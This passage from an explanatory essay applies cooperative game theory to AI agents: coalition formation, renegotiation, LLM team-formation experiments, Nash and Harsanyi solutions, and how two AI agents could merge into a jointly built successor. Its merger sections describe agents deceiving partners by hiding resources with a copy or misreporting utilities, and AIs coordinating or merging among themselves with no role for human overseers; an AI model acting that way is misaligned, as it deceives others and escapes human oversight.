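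The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could choose among these rules. Sending every offer to everyone protects C best, and drawing each proposer at random does almost as well if the core is not empty. But neither rule works if A and B can easily make a deal somewhere else.

### What renegotiation changes

After A and B sign a contract without C, they would still gain by admitting C. If they can amend their contract, they can act as one party and bargain with C over the extra 30. An equal split gives C 15 and leaves A and B with 105, or 52.5 each. Renegotiation recovers the lost 30, but C gets much less than if it had joined at the start.

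Which agents sign first now affects the division but not the total. If each stage of bargaining ends in an equal split of the surplus, the results are:

| First pair to sign | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 52.5 | 52.5 | 15 |
| A and C | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| B and C | 45 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

B and C do worst when they join last, and A does no better by joining last than by signing first with C. A and B both do best by signing with each other. C prefers to sign with A, so it has a reason to make A an offer before B does. Agents may therefore hurry to sign with someone even when they all expect the full group to form eventually.

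*A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions* models this kind of bargaining among three agents, who keep negotiating as long as they have something to gain. The model has a single equilibrium outcome if strategies depend only on the current situation. This outcome matches Nash's bargaining solution if the agents can gain only when all three act together.

Whether AI agents can renegotiate depends on how they bind themselves. A smart contract that nobody can change protects A and B from each other, but it could lock in the loss of 30. A contract that they can change by mutual consent protects them just as well and lets them admit C later.

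### When outsiders share the benefit

In the example, C gets nothing from a deal between A and B. But an outsider sometimes benefits from what a group does, and then it may prefer to stay out.

Suppose three AI agents trade in the same marketplace and could pay for a service that exposes fraudulent sellers. Anyone can read its findings. Ray and Vohra give payoffs for a situation like this:

| Who pays | Payoff for each agent that pays | Payoff for each agent that does not |
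| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1 | n/a |
| Two | 0.25 | 2 |
| Nobody | n/a | 0 |

If one agent refuses to take part, the other two still do better by paying, since each gets 0.25 instead of 0. The agent that stays out gets 2. If all three took part, they would get 3 in total, which is too little to give each of them the 2 it could get as the only outsider. Ray and Vohra find it hard to avoid the conclusion that one agent will stay out, which reduces the total to 2.5.

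Leaving a coalition is less attractive if it causes the remaining members to split up. In one example, three firms sell the same product. A cartel of all three earns the monopoly profit of 36, or 12 each. If one firm leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver earns 16 and the pair earns 16, or 8 each. But each member of the pair could earn 9 by competing separately, so the pair breaks up too. The first firm can foresee that leaving would earn it 9, not 16, so it stays in the cartel and earns 12.

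In both examples, a group's value depends on how everyone else organises, so an offer has to specify how the group will divide its gain for each set of groups that might form outside it. Ray and Vohra provide a procedure for calculating which groups will form when agents are in identical positions. They prove that it is correct in every equilibrium where each proposal has some chance of acceptance.

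Renegotiation might bring the free-riding agent back. If the two sides split the extra 0.5 equally, the agent that stayed out would get 2.25 and each of the others 0.375. But Ray and Vohra point out that the agent has this advantage only because it left, and that another agent might leave once it returns. A contract that binds all three would prevent that second departure, but the agents would still compete to be the one that leaves first. If they all committed to staying out at the same time, they would all get 0.

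Conditional commitments offer a better solution. If two agents bind themselves to pay only if the third does too, the third gets 0 by staying out and 1 by joining. They must do this before the third commits to staying out, because afterwards their commitment would lower each of their payoffs by 0.25 without bringing the third in.

### Searching for the best partition

A large group can be worth less than several smaller ones because coordination takes resources. The problem is then to divide the agents into groups with the highest total value. Three agents can be divided in five ways: all together, all separate, or one of three pairs with the third agent alone. Ten agents can be divided in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion.

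Dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones, avoids checking every partition. It starts with the smallest groups and, for each group, compares the value of keeping it together with the best result from splitting it into two parts, whose best values it has already found. In each comparison, an agent is in the first part, in the second part or outside the group, so the method takes about 3ⁿ steps for n agents. Ten agents require about 59,000 steps, and twenty require about 3.5 billion.

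A computer can easily do this for twenty agents if it already knows what every group is worth, but estimating the values of more than a million groups is probably harder.

Faster methods need far fewer of these values but can miss the best answer. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) considers the simpler task of picking one team. Its method keeps adding the agent that contributes most and stops when no remaining agent would contribute more than it costs. In a simulation with eight candidates, the method achieved 99.5% of the highest possible value with about two agents on average, while using all eight achieved 38.8%. The method did much worse, in some cases as low as 66%, when the estimates were noisy or when agents were more valuable in combination.

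A, B and C are an extreme case of agents that are valuable only in combination. The method would start with the best single agent, but each is worth 0 alone, so it would stop without choosing anyone.

Self-interested agents may not accept even the best partition. They may need side payments to stay in it, and the agents who arrange the groups may prefer a partition with a smaller total value that gives them a larger share.

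### Experiments on group formation

Researchers began with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Yoram Bachrach and colleagues trained agents to negotiate binding agreements on who would form a team and how to divide the gain. The agents learned from experience instead of following a strategy designed for one set of bargaining rules. They outperformed hand-written programs, and their results were consistent with fair divisions as defined in cooperative game theory.

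The experiments in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, from April 2026, tested language models without offers or side payments. Six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, formed teams to answer questions. In each round, each agent said whether it wanted to stay in its team or move, and one agent could move. The game ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Members of a team shared its value equally.

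A partition counted as stable if no single agent said it would prefer another team or working alone. The experiment compared several ways of choosing, with 400 games for each:

| How agents chose | Stable partitions | Share of questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random teams | 28.3% | 58% |
| Join the team with the highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 69% |
| Ask the model directly | 41.8% | 72% |
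| Ask it to reason step by step | 58.4% | 75% |
| Take a majority vote over several chains of reasoning | 62.7% | 77% |
| Ask about skills, gaps, value and coordination costs | 73.2% | 81% |

The last method also made the models' preferences more consistent. With it, they gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% when asked directly. Across the methods, stability rose almost exactly in line with consistency. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four to 57.2% with ten.

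The stability rates seem to measure how settled the models' stated preferences were, rather than whether the teams were in the agents' interests. The paper's formula values a team by its best member's score in each of three skills, minus a penalty for coordination that rises with team size. By that formula, each of the six agents is worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, while no pair is worth as much as 0.20 per member, and larger teams are worth even less. The only stable partition should therefore be six agents working alone, yet the teams had an average of 2.1 members. Agents that joined the team with the highest immediate payoff should also have split up, but they reached a stable partition only about half the time.

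The rules for joining also affect whether coalitions are stable. The paper describes a strong agent that is worth 0.85 alone and a weak one that is worth 0.25. Together they are worth 0.63, or about 0.32 each when split equally. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving, so no partition is stable. This happens only because the weak agent can join without the strong agent's consent and the split is fixed. If the strong agent could refuse, they would stay apart, which also gives the higher total of 1.10.

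### Whether models are worth more together

Even agents with the same goal can lose value through poor communication. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different parts of a puzzle and let them talk for up to 50 exchanges. They compared the pair's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with that of a single agent that had the whole puzzle. They tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and scheduling problems.

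Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1-nano, a weak model, with each of three stronger ones. They treated the scores as coalition values and concluded that, on most of the puzzles, every pair was worth less than its two members' separate values combined. By this calculation, each member's Shapley value was below what it could get alone.

| Stronger model | Its single score | GPT-4.1-nano's single score | Sum | Pair's score, by who speaks first |
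| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.352 | 1.221 | 0.731 or 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.352 | 1.284 | 0.706 or 0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.352 | 1.154 | 0.718 or 0.728 |

The scoring does not support this conclusion. A pair can score at most 1, but all three sums exceed 1, so even a pair that solved every puzzle perfectly would have scored less than the sum. Adding the scores also counts a puzzle twice if it is solved twice, although the second solution adds no value.

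The single scores also don't measure what an agent could get by leaving, because an agent that left would have only its own part of the puzzle, and Sun and colleagues designed the puzzles so that one part is not enough to solve them. The single scores in this comparison come from pairs of identical models. GPT-5 scored 0.932 when working with a copy of itself and 0.994 when it had the whole puzzle.

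Replacing one of two copies of GPT-5 with a weaker model, GPT-4.1-nano, lowered the score from 0.932 to 0.756 or less. But a strong agent may still need a weak partner if that partner holds information that no other agent has.

The comparison between pairs of identical models and a single agent with the whole puzzle is sounder. On average, the pairs scored 28% lower than the single agent. The gap was 44% on spatial puzzles such as mazes and 15% on puzzles such as scheduling. The weakest models' scores fell by about half when they worked in pairs, while the strongest models' scores fell much less.

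Most of the loss came from working with a partner. A single agent given both partial views scored 93–99% as high as it did with the whole puzzle. In failed conversations, agents often invented facts, didn't ask for missing information, or accepted an answer without checking it. Telling agents to cite sources, ask questions, combine both views and recheck the answer recovered about 38% of the loss. An estimate of a group's value based only on its members' skills and information could therefore be much too high, and an agent that seems worth including may add less value than the share it receives.

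## Agreements when utility cannot be freely transferred

The coco value, the Shapley value and the nucleolus all divide a single total, so they assume transferable utility. This assumption fails when an AI agent has no budget or no use for money. It can also fail when agents divide computing time, because an agent may need its first hours badly and its last hours hardly at all. Two agents that must use the same communication standard but prefer different ones face a similar problem, because they cannot each get half of their preferred standard.

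Payments may also be possible but costly. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* models transfers of utility at varying cost, with free transfers and no transfers as the two extremes.

Suppose two agents share a computing cluster with 300 free hours. Agent 1 runs separate simulations, so its utility is the number of hours it gets. Agent 2 refines a forecast, and its utility is the square root of its hours. Neither can use money, and if they don't agree, the cluster stays idle and both get 0. Giving Agent 1 all the hours produces payoffs of (300, 0), giving Agent 2 all of them produces (0, 17.3), and giving 200 to Agent 1 and 100 to Agent 2 produces (200, 10). On a graph, the Pareto frontier is a curve that bulges outwards. The agents have no fixed total of utility to divide, because an extra hour adds a different amount for each of them, and the amount it adds for Agent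 2 shrinks as Agent 2 gets more hours.

### Every efficient deal has its own weights

Any deal on this frontier maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities. To see why, plot every available pair of payoffs, with Agent 1's on the horizontal axis and Agent 2's on the vertical axis. If the agents can use lotteries, they can also reach every point on the straight line between any two available points, so the region of available payoffs is convex, meaning it has no dents.

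Now pick a point P on the frontier. All the points that are better for both agents lie above and to the right of P, and none of them is in the region. A straight line through P can therefore separate the two, with the region on one side and the better points on the other. This line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the better points. Its equation is

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ = c,

where neither a₁ nor a₂ is negative and at least one is positive. No available deal lies beyond the line, so none has a weighted sum greater than c, which is the sum at P. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the weights. If P is a sharp corner, several lines fit and so do several sets of weights.

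The proof needs lotteries when outcomes are indivisible. If two agents can choose only (100, 0), (0, 100) or (40, 40), then (40, 40) is on the frontier, but no weights select it. If lotteries are allowed, a coin flip between the other two outcomes gives each agent 50 on average, so (40, 40) is no longer on the frontier.

The weights also act as exchange rates. At (200, 10), Agent 2 gains 1 unit of utility for every 20 units Agent 1 gives up, so the weights are 1 for Agent 1 and 20 for Agent 2. This rate is exact only for tiny changes. Raising Agent 2's utility from 10 to 11 takes 21 hours from Agent 1, and lowering it from 10 to 9 frees 19.

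### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a different result about weighted sums, which is easy to confuse with this one. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, asks what a utility function for a whole group should look like. Suppose the group's function ranks lotteries by their expected utility, as each member's does. Suppose also that whenever every member considers one option at least as good as another, the group's function agrees. Then it must have the form

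U = b + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

where b is a constant and none of the weights is negative.

The theorem concerns a single ranking of all possible options, with weights that stay the same whichever options are available. In the argument about the frontier, the weights are chosen to fit a single deal, however the agents reached it, and they can change if the options change.

In the cluster example, Nash's bargaining solution gives 200 hours to Agent 1 and 100 to Agent 2, which corresponds to weights of 1 and 20 on their utilities. If only 75 hours are free, it gives 50 to Agent 1 and 25 to Agent 2, and the weights become 1 and 10. A single decision-maker with fixed weights of 1 and 20 would give all 75 hours to Agent 2. So agents that bargain again each time don't behave like a single agent with a fixed weighted goal, which matters if they later merge.

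Neither result determines which weights to use. In his paper, Harsanyi bases them on comparisons of how much different people gain or lose and discusses how far facts about those people can settle such comparisons, but bargaining agents need another source for their weights.

### Testing a deal with an imaginary currency

One way to find the weights is to pretend that the agents can pay each other at the exchange rates of a particular deal, and then check whether they would want to. Myerson, in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory*, argues that this method can extend any solution designed for transferable utility to cases without it. The steps are:

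1. Pick a deal on the Pareto frontier.
2. Read off its weights from the slope of the frontier.
3. Multiply each agent's utility by its weight, which expresses both utilities in one imaginary currency.
4. Divide the highest total in that currency with a rule for transferable utility, such as the coco value or the Shapley value.
5. Divide each agent's share by its weight to convert it back into that agent's own utility.
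6. Accept the deal only if the result is the deal picked at the start.

The table applies this test to three ways of dividing the 300 hours. Both agents get 0 without a deal, so the rule in the fourth step splits the total equally.

| Deal tested (Agent 1, Agent 2) | Weights | Highest total | Each agent's share | Converted back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150, 12.2 | 1 and 24.5 | 450 | 225 | 225, 9.2 |
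| 200, 10 | 1 and 20 | 400 | 200 | 200, 10 |
| 275, 5 | 1 and 10 | 325 | 162.5 | 162.5, 16.25 |

Only the middle deal passes. The payoffs in the last row are far from feasible, since Agent 2 would need 264 hours to get 16.25 and Agent 1 would need another 162.5 hours. At (275, 5), a unit of Agent 2's utility is worth little in the imaginary currency, so an equal share of the currency converts into a large amount of that utility. The payoffs in the first row are closer to feasible, but they would still take about 309 hours.

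Payments in the imaginary currency move the agents along the straight line that touches the frontier at the tested deal. Everywhere else, that line lies outside the frontier, so any payment the rule recommends would lead to an outcome the agents can't reach. The accepted deal is therefore the one at which neither agent owes the other anything.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, considers an outcome acceptable only if some scaling of the agents' utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. This means that the agents share the gain fairly in the scaled units and that the scaled total is as large as possible. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, describes finding the scaling weights as a fixed-point problem, in which assumed weights lead to a solution and the solution must lead back to the same weights.

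### Why this gives the Nash solution and the coco value

A deal that passes this test with the coco value is called a coco equilibrium. In pure bargaining, where either agent can refuse and leave both at the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), it is always Nash's solution. Let g₁ and g₂ be the agents' gains over the disagreement point. Each agent can guarantee the relative payoff of the disagreement point by refusing, so neither can do better in a fight, and the coco value splits the surplus in the imaginary currency equally:

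a₁g₁ = a₂g₂.

Call this common amount G. The accepted deal also has the highest weighted sum, so any other deal with gains of x₁ and x₂ must satisfy

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ ≤ 2G.

Two positive numbers that add up to at most 2G have a product of at most G². So a₁x₁ × a₂x₂ is at most a₁g₁ × a₂g₂, and dividing both sides by a₁a₂ shows that x₁x₂ is at most g₁g₂. The accepted deal therefore has the largest product of gains, which is Nash's definition. Salamanca Lugo, in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*, gives the same construction and notes that the weights are determined by the bargain rather than fixed in advance.

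An example from Treutlein has a disagreement point above zero. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either agent's goal. Alice gets 1 unit of utility from every unit spent on her goal. Bob gets √(2x) from each agent who spends x units on his goal, so the first units each agent spends help him most. Without a deal, each spends everything on its own goal, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16. Under Nash's solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 3.15 on hers, so she gains 1.31 and he gains 0.68. The exchange rate at that point is 1.92 units of Alice's utility for each unit of Bob's. Weighted by this rate, Bob's gain is 0.68 × 1.92 = 1.31, which equals Alice's.

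Alice and Bob each spend 1.85 units on Bob's goal because both apply the same exchange rate. Suppose instead that Alice stopped helping Bob when giving him one more unit of utility would reduce hers by 1, while Bob kept spending on himself until one more unit for him would reduce hers by 3. If she then produced slightly more for him and he produced slightly less for himself, both would gain. Treutlein proves that when agents act separately and have smooth frontiers, they reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities.

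When agents can pay each other freely, the frontier is a straight line and every point on it has equal weights, so the imaginary currency is the same as real money. In the reservoir example, the coco value is 10 for Alice and 70 for Bob. The test produces those payoffs whichever deal it starts from, so only the deal that already pays them 10 and 70 passes. The test's result also depends on threats, as the coco value does, whether or not the agents can make payments.

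### Harsanyi's solution for larger groups

With three or more agents, each agent's fallback depends on what smaller groups would do. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, gave a solution that covers these groups too. All of them use the same weights. If agents i and j are both in group S, each must gain as much from the other's presence, in the imaginary currency:

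aᵢ × (i's payoff in S − i's payoff in S without j) = aⱼ × (j's payoff in S − j's payoff in S without i).

We start with guessed weights and work upwards from single agents to pairs and finally to the whole group. The weights are right if the final deal has the highest weighted sum the whole group can reach. If the agents can make payments and no group can harm another, the result is the Shapley value. In Harsanyi's full version, which extends Nash's solution, each group also chooses what it would do if it fought everyone else. Applying the coco value to every group in the imaginary currency gives the same solutions.

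A solution may not exist if agents cannot throw value away. In an example from Salamanca Lugo, with the payoffs multiplied by 18, only one pair out of three agents can carry out a project, and the third agent gets nothing:

| Pair that carries out the project | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

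The three agents can agree on a lottery over the projects. Every project gives a total utility of 18, so the weights for the whole group are equal. But equal weights would require Agents 1 and 2 to gain equally from their own project, and Agent 2 always gets twice as much as Agent 1. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 would equalise the weighted gains in every pair, but the resulting deal for all three would have a weighted sum of 22.8, when 24 is possible.

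If Agent 2 can discard part of its payoff, the first pair can reach (6, 6), and so can Agents 1 and 3. A solution now exists with payoffs of (4, 7, 7), which the agents reach by giving each project a one-in-three chance. No agent discards anything in the final deal, so the option to discard matters only because it determines what the pairs would do by themselves.

Harsanyi proved that a solution exists under three further conditions. Payoffs must have upper and lower limits, no agent's payoff may be completely determined by the others', and the frontier must have no corners, so that each point has only one set of weights. He suggested handling corners by rounding them off and then making the rounding smaller and smaller.

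The solution is unique for two agents, and for any number of agents that can make payments. Harsanyi stated that three or more agents who can't make payments can have several solutions with different payoffs, but he gave no example. This may happen because the weights affect how each pair would divide its gain, those divisions affect the final deal, and the final deal determines the weights. Two different sets of weights might then each lead to a deal that implies that same set. The agents would still have to bargain over which solution to use.

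Shapley's version of the test is easier to apply but less convincing. It values each smaller group as if its members could pay each other in the imaginary currency, and requires only the final deal to be possible. Alvin Roth criticised it in 1980 with an example like this one. Agents 1 and 2 can get 30 each by working together, while either of them would get only 6 by working with Agent 3, who would get 54, so Agents 1 and 2 prefer each other. But every pair has a total of 60, so Shapley's version treats the three agents alike and gives each 20. Harsanyi's solution takes into account that Agent 3 cannot share its 54, and gives (28, 28, 4). Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, worked out Harsanyi's solution for Roth's example and a similar one, and found that it largely matched what one would expect.

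### Rescaling and normalising

Agents cannot get more from these solutions by measuring utility in different units. If Agent 2 multiplies its utility by 100, its payoff from 100 hours of computing time becomes 1,000 instead of 10. Agent 1 now gives up only a fifth of an hour to give Agent 2 one more unit of utility, so Agent 2's weight falls from 20 to 0.2. Agent 2's share in the imaginary currency is still 200, and it still gets 100 hours. Adding a constant to its utility raises its payoff and its fallback by the same amount, so its gain is unchanged.

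Maximizing the sum of utilities does not have this property. With the original utilities, it gives Agent 2 a quarter of an hour, but after Agent 2 multiplies its utility by 100, it gives Agent 2 all 300 hours.

An obvious fix is to normalise the utilities, or put them on a standard scale, before adding them. One method sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Another rescales both utility functions so that their payoffs have the same variance.

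| Rule | Hours for Agent 1 | Hours for Agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale from 0 to 1, then add | 225 | 75 |
| Nash's solution | 200 | 100 |
| Equal variance, then add | 187.5 | 112.5 |

The result in the last row depends on the assumption that every division of the hours is equally likely, and a different assumption would give a different result. Agent 1 would argue for the scale from 0 to 1 and Agent 2 for equal variance, so normalising would leave them disagreeing about which scale to use instead of how to divide the hours.

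Normalised sums can also ignore what agents could get without a deal. Suppose Agent 1 could use 240 of the 300 hours without Agent 2's consent. The first rule would still give it only 225, so Agent 1 would refuse. Nash's solution takes the 240 hours as Agent 1's starting point and gives 280 hours to Agent 1 and 20 to Agent 2.

Treutlein gives an example in which equal variance fails in the same way. Without a compromise, both agents get 0. The rule selects an alternative that gives them −1 and 3 because it has the highest normalised sum, although the first agent would be better off refusing. Treutlein therefore recommends choosing a deal directly and deriving the weights from it.

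William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue for equal variance because, under certain assumptions, it gives everyone equal influence over the result. That is a good reason to use it in a vote, where the losers have to accept the outcome, but a weak one in a negotiation that either side can leave.

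## How two agents could merge into one

Agents that bargain over every decision separately lose time, have to enforce each agreement, and miss deals because each hides what it wants. They could instead bargain once and hand everything to a single agent that pursues an agreed goal from then on. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this choice with the one that two companies face. Companies that trade have to negotiate, enforce their contracts and cope with each other's secrets. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but they have to keep managers and employees in line, since those people still have interests of their own.

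Two AI agents might avoid the need for ongoing supervision by designing a new agent that wants exactly what they agreed on. They would only need to check it once, while they build it. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into one agent. Minds that cannot merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same joint goal while a trusted third party checks that they all do so. But this process might stop at two large groups, since no third party would be left to check the final rewrite.

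### Building a successor together

In 2009, Dai turned the idea into a procedure that he called secure joint construction. It builds on a suggestion by Tim Freeman for proving what code an agent runs, in which the agent rebuilds itself from scratch while the other side watches. Dai's procedure produces one new agent instead:

1. The agents bargain over a design. One proposes a program for the new agent, the other makes a counter-proposal, and they continue until they agree.
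2. They build the machine together, and each monitors the construction to make sure that the machine runs the agreed program.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the new agent and shuts down.

Agent A might hand over its processors to the successor, and Agent B might then keep its data. Dai's solution is to write this case into the successor's program. If both agents transfer their resources, the successor carries out the joint plan. If only one does, the successor acts exactly as that agent would have acted. A therefore loses nothing by transferring first, so B can't exploit it by holding back.

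In the prisoner's dilemma, the successor would work like the mediator described earlier. If both agents transferred their resources to it, it would cooperate for both, and if only one did, it would defect on that agent's behalf. Transferring is therefore never worse than holding back, and the agents don't have to find an outsider they both trust.

The agents could also program a harsher response to an agent that holds back its resources. The harshest possible punishment lets them reach any joint plan that gives each agent at least its min-max payoff, the same range as in the commitment folk theorem. But the punishment may also hurt the agent that did transfer its resources, and the other agent may have failed to transfer by accident.

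All of this requires the successor to know whether a transfer is complete. Suppose B has 40 units of resources, hands over 30 and hides 10 with a copy of itself. If the successor doesn't notice, it carries out the joint plan while the copy spends the 10 units on B's own goal. B therefore gains by hiding some of its resources, even though it would gain nothing by openly keeping them all. Processors in a known data centre are easier to merge safely than money or software, which an agent can move or copy.

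Joint construction also partly answers the objection that an agent can show code it isn't running. Dai thinks checking a new agent during its construction is much easier than verifying what an existing agent runs. That seems right, but each side must be able to recognise a hidden flaw in the joint design, and a weaker agent could easily miss one that a stronger agent had planted.

Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist. The agents need a building site that both can inspect in full, and a way to hand over control that neither can reverse. Existing work has more modest aims. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes equipment for monitoring existing AI hardware that would disclose only information both sides had agreed to share. Its author hopes critics will find flaws in the design before anyone attacks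 the system in a laboratory. Even if the equipment works, knowing how a facility uses its chips falls far short of knowing what the program on those chips will do.

Secure joint construction replaces enforcement, but the agents still have to bargain over what to build. Dai told a critic that he was trying to eliminate courts, and that he assumed the agents had some way to reach an agreement. In the reservoir example, Alice and Bob could build a successor that releases the water steadily and makes 80, but they would still have to settle whether 10 or 40 of that 80 should serve Alice's goal. A merger may make the bargaining harder, because one negotiation covers everything the two agents will ever do and neither can leave later.

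### Which goal the successor gets

As the argument about the frontier showed, every efficient deal maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The obvious goal for the successor is therefore

U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂.

How well this works depends on the shape of the utilities. Suppose the successor has 100 hours of computing time to divide between the two agents' goals, and each agent's utility is the number of hours its goal receives. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each hour adds 0.6 to the weighted total if it goes to Agent 1's goal and 0.4 if it goes to Agent 2's, so the successor gives all 100 hours to Agent 1's goal. With equal weights, every split gives a total of 50, so the successor has no reason to prefer one split to another. Even a small side benefit could then lead it to give all the hours to one agent's goal.

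Now suppose that each agent's utility is the square root of its hours, so the first hours are worth most. The successor shifts hours from one goal to the other until a little more time would add equally to the weighted sum on either side:

0.6/√h₁ = 0.4/√h₂.

h₁ is then 1.5² = 2.25 times h₂, so Agent 1's goal gets about 69% of the hours and Agent 2's about 31%.

| Weights | Agent 1's hours if both utilities are linear | Agent 1's hours if both are square roots |
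| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 100 | 50 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 100 | 52 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 100 | 99 |

With square-root utilities, the agents can get any split they have bargained for by choosing the right weights. Weights alone aren't enough if utilities are linear. The agents could then give the successor equal weights and an explicit rule for breaking the tie, such as 60 hours for Agent 1's goal and 40 for Agent 2's. Or they could hold a lottery that gives the successor a 60% chance of adopting only Agent 1's goal and a 40% chance of adopting only Agent 2's. The agents' average payoffs are 60 and 40 either way.

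A lottery is wasteful when the agents value their first hours most. If each agent's utility is the square root of its hours, a fair coin flip for all 100 hours gives each an expected utility of 5, while an even split gives each 7.07 for certain. So the agents should use a lottery only where the utility frontier is flat.

If the agents hold the draw before they transfer their resources, the loser can keep its resources and refuse to merge. The successor should make the draw after both transfers, using a method that neither agent can rig, such as adding two numbers that the agents chose in secret.

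### Paperclips and staples

Two agents can both benefit from merging even when no weighted sum of their utility functions would be acceptable to both as the merged agent's goal. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another AI has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or each convert half the universe.

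Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that gives their goals equal weight, and it would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip target or a 94% chance of reaching the staple target. The successor will always choose paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it refuses to merge. It might well accept a fair coin flip between the two goals, which would give it a 47% chance of success.

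The successor would never prefer that coin flip. In expected-utility theory, a lottery is worth the average of its possible results, which is ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.94 = 0.945 here, less than the 0.95 the successor gets from choosing paperclips. An average can't exceed the larger of two numbers, so the flip can't beat the better option whatever weights the AIs give the two goals. They could choose weights that make the goals exactly equal in value, but the next piece of news about either goal's chances would break the tie.

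Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standard definition may be willing to merge only into an AI that is not. He took this as a sign that decision theorists designed the definition for individuals, and that it doesn't suit agents that represent groups.

A simple reply is to flip the coin before the successor has a goal. Both AIs hand over their resources, a coin that both trust selects paperclips or staples, and the successor then maximises that goal like any other rational agent. The coin can be biased. Suppose that in a war the paperclip AI would win 60% of the time, the staple AI would win 30% of the time, and both would lose the remaining 10%. If the successor is sure to reach whichever goal the coin selects, both AIs do better than war with any coin that selects paperclips between 60% and 70% of the time.

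This reply works for all-or-nothing goals. It is less attractive if the agents could have compromised later, since a successor that has adopted one goal has no reason to pursue the other. Some researchers would rather change the theory. Scott Garrabrant rejects independence, the axiom behind the averaging rule, because he thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values, such as fairness, that they agreed on earlier.

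### One goal or a coalition

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that merging agents should not aim for a weighted sum, because nothing in the successor would protect each side's interests separately. The successor would apply the weights even in situations the agents overlooked when they chose them.

The computing cluster from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. Agent 1's utility is its number of hours, and Agent 2's is the square root of its hours. The agents might merge with weights of 1 and 20, which suit a cluster with 300 free hours. If a breakdown then leaves only 75 hours, the successor gives all of them to Agent 2's goal, whereas a new negotiation would have given 50 to Agent 1.

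Ngo also points out that agents may have to ask each other about their utilities, and may lie when they answer. In the same example, Agent 2 gets 100 of the 300 hours if it tells the truth. If it claims that its utility is linear, like Agent 1's, the agents seem to be in identical positions and get 150 hours each.

Ngo's alternative is coalitional agency, in which the merged agent is a coalition whose parts keep some control over its decisions. The original agents would bargain over a decision procedure instead of a list of weights. They should choose one that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by following it honestly. The best-known example he gives is sharing a cake by having one side cut and the other choose. The parts could also vote, take charge of different types of decision, or draw lots for who decides. He also sketches a more elaborate agent that combines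 its parts' beliefs through a prediction market and selects plans by auction, but he calls this work vague and tentative.

The main reply starts from the utility each agent expects before the merger. If a proposed design is not on the Pareto frontier, some other design is better for both agents, so they should choose it. Every point on the frontier maximises a weighted sum of the two agents' expected utilities, so an efficient merger produces an agent that maximises such a sum. If the frontier is flat, a lottery first determines the weights.

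This reply is stronger than it may seem. Suppose the two agents know in advance that the cluster will have either 300 or 75 hours each year, with equal probability.

| Arrangement | Hours in a good year (Agent 1, Agent 2) | Hours in a bad year | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bargain afresh each year | 200, 100 | 50, 25 | 125, 7.5 |
| Merge with weights of 1 and 15.8 | 237.5, 62.5 | 12.5, 62.5 | 125, 7.9 |
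| Merge with weights of 1 and 20 | 200, 100 | 0, 75 | 100, 9.3 |

With weights chosen for both kinds of year, Agent 2's goal gets a steady 62.5 hours. Agent 2 is better off than under yearly bargaining, and Agent 1 is no worse off because it cares only about its average. The agents miss this gain when they bargain yearly because they can't trade hours in a good year for hours in a bad one.

The last row shows what happens if the agents merge without considering bad years. The outcome is still efficient, as the theorem implies, but Agent 1 gets an average of 100 instead of 125. Maximizing a weighted sum guarantees efficiency, but an agent may not get what it expected when it agreed to merge.

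Even agents with linear utilities can both do better on average with a successor that gives everything to one side than with an equal split. Suppose the successor will have 100 units of resources. One agent's goal will take 1 unit of resources per unit of utility and the other's will take 2. The agents don't yet know whose goal will be easier, and each is equally likely to have the easier one. If they divide the resources equally, each gets 50 or 25 units of utility, an average of 37.5. If the successor always serves the easier goal, each gets 100 or 0, an average of 50.

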